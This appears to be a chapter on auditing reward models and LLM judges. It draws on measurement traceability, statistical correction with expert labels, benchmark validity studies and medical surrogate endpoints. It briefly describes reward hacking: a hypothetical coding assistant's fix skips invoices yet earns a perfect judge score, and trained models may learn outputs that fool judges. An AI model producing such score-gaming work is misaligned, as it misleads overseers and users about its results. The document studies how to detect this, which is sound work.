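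Successive corrections to a standard should normally get smaller as it settles. The new kilogram hasn't settled yet, because the latest comparison increased the total adjustment from 7 to 12 micrograms, although both figures lie within the stated uncertainty. Small corrections aren't enough to show that a standard has settled, since a hundred of them in one direction can add up to a large change. Evidence from outside the revision process can help distinguish settling from slow drift. For a reward model, it might come from customers' complaints or from experts who have never seen the model's scores.

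The timing of a revision also matters. The kilogram committee published its conditions four years before it judged them met, so anyone can see that the word "consistent" later disappeared. A developer who drops a criterion just after a model has learned to violate it deserves more suspicion than one who announced the change beforehand. But a revision that raises the favored model's score can still be a correction. For example, deleting the test for the old error message would give Fix B a perfect result, and anyone who reads that test can see why it should be deleted.

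## Auditing the standard

An auditor can't compare a privileged signal with the target, but can examine where the signal comes from and how it behaves when somebody relies on it. Measurement laboratories have strict rules for documenting how they reach a result, and many of these rules also apply to rewards.

### The chain behind a score

A grocer can trust a shop scale because an inspector tested it with a set of weights, a laboratory compared those weights with better ones, and so on up to a national laboratory that can produce a kilogram from its definition. In the official vocabulary of measurement, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a result has *metrological traceability* (entry 2.41) if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the stated uncertainty.

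Laboratories list those shares in an uncertainty budget, which JCGM defines as a statement of the uncertainty, its components, and how to calculate and combine them. Independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the reference weight contributes 3 milligrams and the balance 4, the total is √(9 + 16) = 5 milligrams. Reducing the weight's share to 1 milligram would lower the total only to 4.1, while reducing the balance's share to 1 would lower it to 3.2, so the budget shows that the balance is the part of the chain that most needs work.

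A model judge's grade also depends on a series of earlier steps. The judge applies a rubric or imitates a reward model. The reward model came from the views of annotators, who followed instructions that somebody wrote to describe the target.

| Link | What can go wrong | Usual evidence | Uncertainty usually reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge to rubric or reward model | The judge misreads a criterion | Agreement with some human grades | Sometimes |
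| Rubric or reward model to annotators | It omits something annotators cared about | Accuracy on held-out human choices | Sometimes |
| Annotators to instructions | Annotators misunderstand the task | Agreement among annotators | No |
| Instructions to target | The instructions ask for the wrong thing | None | No |

Annotators may all misread the instructions in the same way, so their agreement doesn't fill the gap in the third row. Even the first link often goes unchecked. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or apply a rough correction, such as asking the judge several times.

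*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is unusually open about where its ground-truth labels came from. In its code-quality tests, human experts scored 15 of the 54 cases, and a model calibrated to those experts labeled the other 39. The judge's reported agreement with "ground truth" is therefore mostly agreement with another model, which the paper lists as a weakness.

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, proposed treating every benchmark as an instrument with a stated precision. Their example is WordSim-353, for which 13 to 16 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10. More than 1,500 publications had cited it, but Welty and colleagues note that researchers commonly compare two systems on such datasets without reporting whether the ratings are precise enough to tell the systems apart. They also count a benchmark as a new instrument after any change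 to the raters' guidelines. By the same reasoning, a rubric revised during grading would be a new instrument.

The link from instructions to target has what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, which comes from the limited detail in the definition of what is being measured. Suppose the instructions ask experts whether a fix "works" without mentioning skipped invoices, and 5% of fixes skip an invoice. However many experts grade the fixes, the pass rate is uncertain by 5 points until someone decides whether a fix that skips an invoice works.

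According to the vocabulary, a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose. BIPM's working kilograms were off by 35 micrograms even though they had a documented chain and an estimated uncertainty of 7 micrograms. Some organizations cite a certificate instead of a documented chain, and NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019) cautions that a NIST test number is no evidence that another organization's measurement is traceable. A statement that a judge "was validated against experts" is similarly uninformative unless it specifies which experts, which outputs and when.

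### Correcting a judge with expert labels

An auditor can measure the gap between a judge and the experts by having both grade some of the same outputs. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for using that gap when combining many predictions with a few trusted labels. The method gives valid margins of error however poor the predictions are.

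Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. The auditor draws another 400 at random from the same source, and experts grade those as well. On the 400, the judge passes 81% and the experts pass 70%, so the judge is too generous by 11 points. The corrected rate is

80 − (81 − 70) = 69%.

This is slightly below the experts' own 70% because the judge's grades suggest that the 400 were a little better than the rest.

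To find the margin of error, score each of the 400 as 1 if only the judge passed it, −1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agreed. If they disagree on 15% of items, the average of the squared scores is 0.15 and the average score is 0.11, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.11², or about 0.138. The standard error of the corrected rate is

√(0.138/400 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

| Method | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
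|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.4 points | 79.2 to 80.8 |
| Experts alone | 70% | 2.3 points | 65.5 to 74.5 |
| Judge corrected by experts | 69% | 1.9 points | 65.3 to 72.7 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is far from the experts' figure. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found, in tests on real data, that treating predictions as truth always produced an interval that missed the true value. With their correction, they needed 189 human-labeled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

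The sample has to be random. If the experts grade only outputs that somebody found interesting, the gap on those outputs may differ from the gap on the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a tool, evalstats, that draws the sample for human labeling and checks whether the labeled items look representative before correcting anything.

The correction can also become outdated when the model changes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for two separate rates, how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones. In the example, the 60 disagreements must consist of 52 outputs that only the judge passed and 8 that only the experts passed. The judge therefore passed 272 of the 280 good outputs (97%) and 52 of the 120 bad ones (43%). Suppose it passes 70% of a new model's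 outputs. Subtracting the old gap of 11 points gives 59%. But if the judge's two rates haven't changed, the share x of good outputs satisfies

0.97x + 0.43(1 − x) = 0.70,

which makes x 50%. The gap has grown because there are more bad outputs for the judge to pass by mistake. The second method handles this correctly, but if the new model has learned to write bad outputs that the judge likes, the 43% is out of date too. The auditor then needs fresh expert labels.

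### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels a judge can replace. They consider pass-or-fail grades and methods that are unbiased and draw their samples at random. However many outputs the judge grades, it can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1/(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example r² is about 0.40, so the limit is about 1.65. The 400 expert labels can never be worth more than about 660, and the simple correction above makes them worth about 580.

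If the judge agrees with the experts less often than the evaluated model succeeds, the limit is never more than 2. (The example falls outside this case, since the judge agrees on 85% of items and the model succeeds on 70%.) If a strong model succeeds on 95% of tasks and the judge agrees with the experts on 90%, the judge makes twice as many mistakes as there are failures to find. This is common with new models, which may be better than any available judge. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that a pass-or-fail judge could more than double the value of the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are still possible where checking a task is far easier than doing it, as with counting invoices.

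They also show that high agreement doesn't prevent bias. A judge that agrees with the experts 85% of the time can overstate one model's pass rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so it might rank the two wrongly even if their true rates differ by nearly 30. When they used Llama-3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, to grade ten leading models, the ranking changed a great deal.

A more basic limit is that all these methods correct the judge to match the experts, so they leave the experts' own errors in place. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit by letting the human label represent the "latent truth". If the experts overlook blank postcodes, the corrected rate of 69% includes every fix that mishandles them.

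An uncertainty budget can account for part of this. If the pass rate typically varies by 3 points between panels of experts, and the auditor used just one panel, the total uncertainty is √(1.9² + 3²), or about 3.6 points instead of 1.9. But comparing panels can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

### A well-predicted label that was wrong

A second signal can sometimes reveal a problem with the standard. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

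Obermeyer's team counted the patients' chronic illnesses instead. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, which made Black patients look healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

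The count of illnesses is also a proxy, since an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. But people with less access to care probably have more undiagnosed illnesses, so this error would make the gap look smaller than it was. The team could therefore use the count to detect bias in the first signal, even though the count was imperfect. They then worked with the manufacturer to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

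### What a benchmark score predicts

An auditor can also test whether a standard predicts what people use it to predict. Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often the reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The benchmark is useful for this purpose only if training with higher-scoring reward models produces better models.

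Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this on 14 reward models for mathematics. They had each model pick the best of up to 1,024 answers and measured how far its scores diverged from actual correctness as the number of answers grew. A test built like the mathematics part of RewardBench explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in this divergence across models.

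They attribute part of the failure to the test's answers. People wrote the correct solutions, which averaged about 219 tokens, while a version of GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, which were usually much longer, so a reward model could do well by scoring short answers higher. When Kim and colleagues compared multiple correct and incorrect answers from a variety of models, the test explained 84% to 94% of the differences. But the tests that best predicted this measure weren't the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, so an auditor has to decide which outcome matters.

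Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a stronger relationship in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the ground truth for the others. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Their reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from, which accuracy should detect well. Commercial and academic reward models differ in many other ways, which probably explains much of the contrast with the other study. Even in this study, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, and within mathematics the correlation for reinforcement learning was only 0.15.

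The outcome in such a test needs auditing too. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to the benchmark questions that best predicted which models people would find helpful. Its "ground truth" helpfulness ranking came from a reward model, ArmoRM. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the reweighting raised the rank correlation with helpfulness from 0.15 to 0.71, but the correlation reached only 0.33 when another reward model replaced ArmoRM.

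A benchmark can also predict one desirable quality but not another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their results on tests of social judgment. In the stereotype tests, a reward model scored two continuations of the same text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it.

| Result compared with the RewardBench score | Rank correlation |
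|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical questions | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Amount of gender bias in a separate test | −0.09 |

With only 24 models, both gender figures could be due to chance. The figures for race and religion come mostly from differences between model families and vanish within families. A developer choosing between two reward models of the same family would therefore learn little from the benchmark about the models' bias.

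Averages can also hide bias. Skywork-8B, a leading reward model, preferred the continuation that went against the stereotype in about 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figure was about 57% for race and 36% for gender. In one test, ArmoRM had almost no preference between male and female pronouns, but in another it showed the strongest gender stereotyping of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. Test results also depend on how the prompt is worded. On one set of common-sense ethical questions, a reward model's accuracy rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

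### Surrogate endpoints

Even a signal that predicts an outcome well can be dangerous to optimize. Medical researchers have long seen this with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as death. Trials that use surrogate endpoints can be shorter and smaller.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment and randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also harmed the heart in ways that counting those beats didn't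 capture.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Its central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome that matters. Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. The two drugs in CAST failed this condition badly, because patients taking them had fewer irregular beats and died more often.

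For a model judge, the treatment is training on the judge's scores. The criterion requires that a given score mean the same thing before and after training. Suppose experts accept 85% of the original assistant's fixes that the judge scores at 0.9, but only 60% of the trained assistant's fixes with the same score. The judge has then failed as a surrogate, even if its scores correlated well with the experts' verdicts before training. A developer can check this with a short trial run and a few hundred expert grades for each version of the assistant.

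A judge that passes the test once may still fail later, because longer training may expose a flaw that the trial run missed, just as a surrogate that works for one drug can fail for another. Validating a surrogate is also easier in medicine, because nobody disputes that death matters and hospitals record it reliably. For the judge, the experts' verdict serves as the true outcome, T, but that verdict is another proxy.

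### Signals kept out of training

Training favors outputs with high scores, but an output can score highly because it is good or because the signal contains an error in its favor. Suppose a score is the sum of an output's quality and an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average will then, on average, be 1 point better than average, and error will add the other point. The score alone doesn't show how much of the 2 points is error.

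A second signal that played no part in choosing the answers avoids this problem if its errors are independent of the first signal's. Its readings for these answers will then average 1, which is correct. If its errors are just as large as the first signal's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, its readings will average 1.5. Keeping a signal out of training therefore helps most when the signal also comes from a different source.

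A signal withheld from training is better evidence than one used in training, even when it is less accurate on ordinary answers, because averaging over many answers cancels random errors but not errors that training has selected. An auditor should still ask how often the developer has used the withheld signal to choose between versions of the model.

### Auditing the invoice judge

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant treats the model judge and its rubric as ground truth. The judge gave 1.00 to Fix A, which skips the invoice, and 0.75 to Fix B, which repairs the address code. An auditor could apply all of these checks here.

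| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the chain | Nobody asked the shop owner before choosing the rubric's criteria and weights | Whether the weights happen to be right |
| Have experts grade a random sample of fixes | The judge passes many fixes that hide a problem | Faults the experts overlook too |
| Compare scores with later complaints | Fixes with high scores cause as many complaints as those with low scores | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
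| Train briefly on the judge's scores | Experts accept fewer fixes at the same score than before | Flaws that only longer training would find |
| Count the invoices sent, and keep the count out of training | Fix A leaves some invoices unsent | Invoices that go out with the wrong amount |

Counting invoices is the easiest check and would expose Fix A on the first night that a customer left the postcode blank. But someone has to think of it, and nothing in the rubric suggests that invoices might go missing. The auditor is more likely to discover the problem through the expert sample, by reading the fixes that the judge passed and the experts rejected, and asking the experts why.

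The auditor should choose the sample after training has finished and without the developer's help. A developer who knows which fixes the experts will grade can improve those and leave the rest as they were. The auditor also needs the rubric's earlier versions, the experts' individual grades and a copy of the assistant from before training. Without that copy, nobody can check whether a score of 0.9 still indicates the same quality as it did before training.
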